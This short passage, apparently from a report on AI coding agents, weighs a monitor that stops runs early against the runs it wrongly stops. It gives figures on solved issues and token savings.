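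The monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. In 1,000 runs, the agent would solve about 158 issues instead of 183, using about two thirds of the tokens. That is roughly a quarter fewer tokens per solved issue, which is a good trade for someone with many issues and a limited budget, but if someone needs one particular issue solved, the monitor has about a one-in-seven chance of stopping a run that would have solved it.
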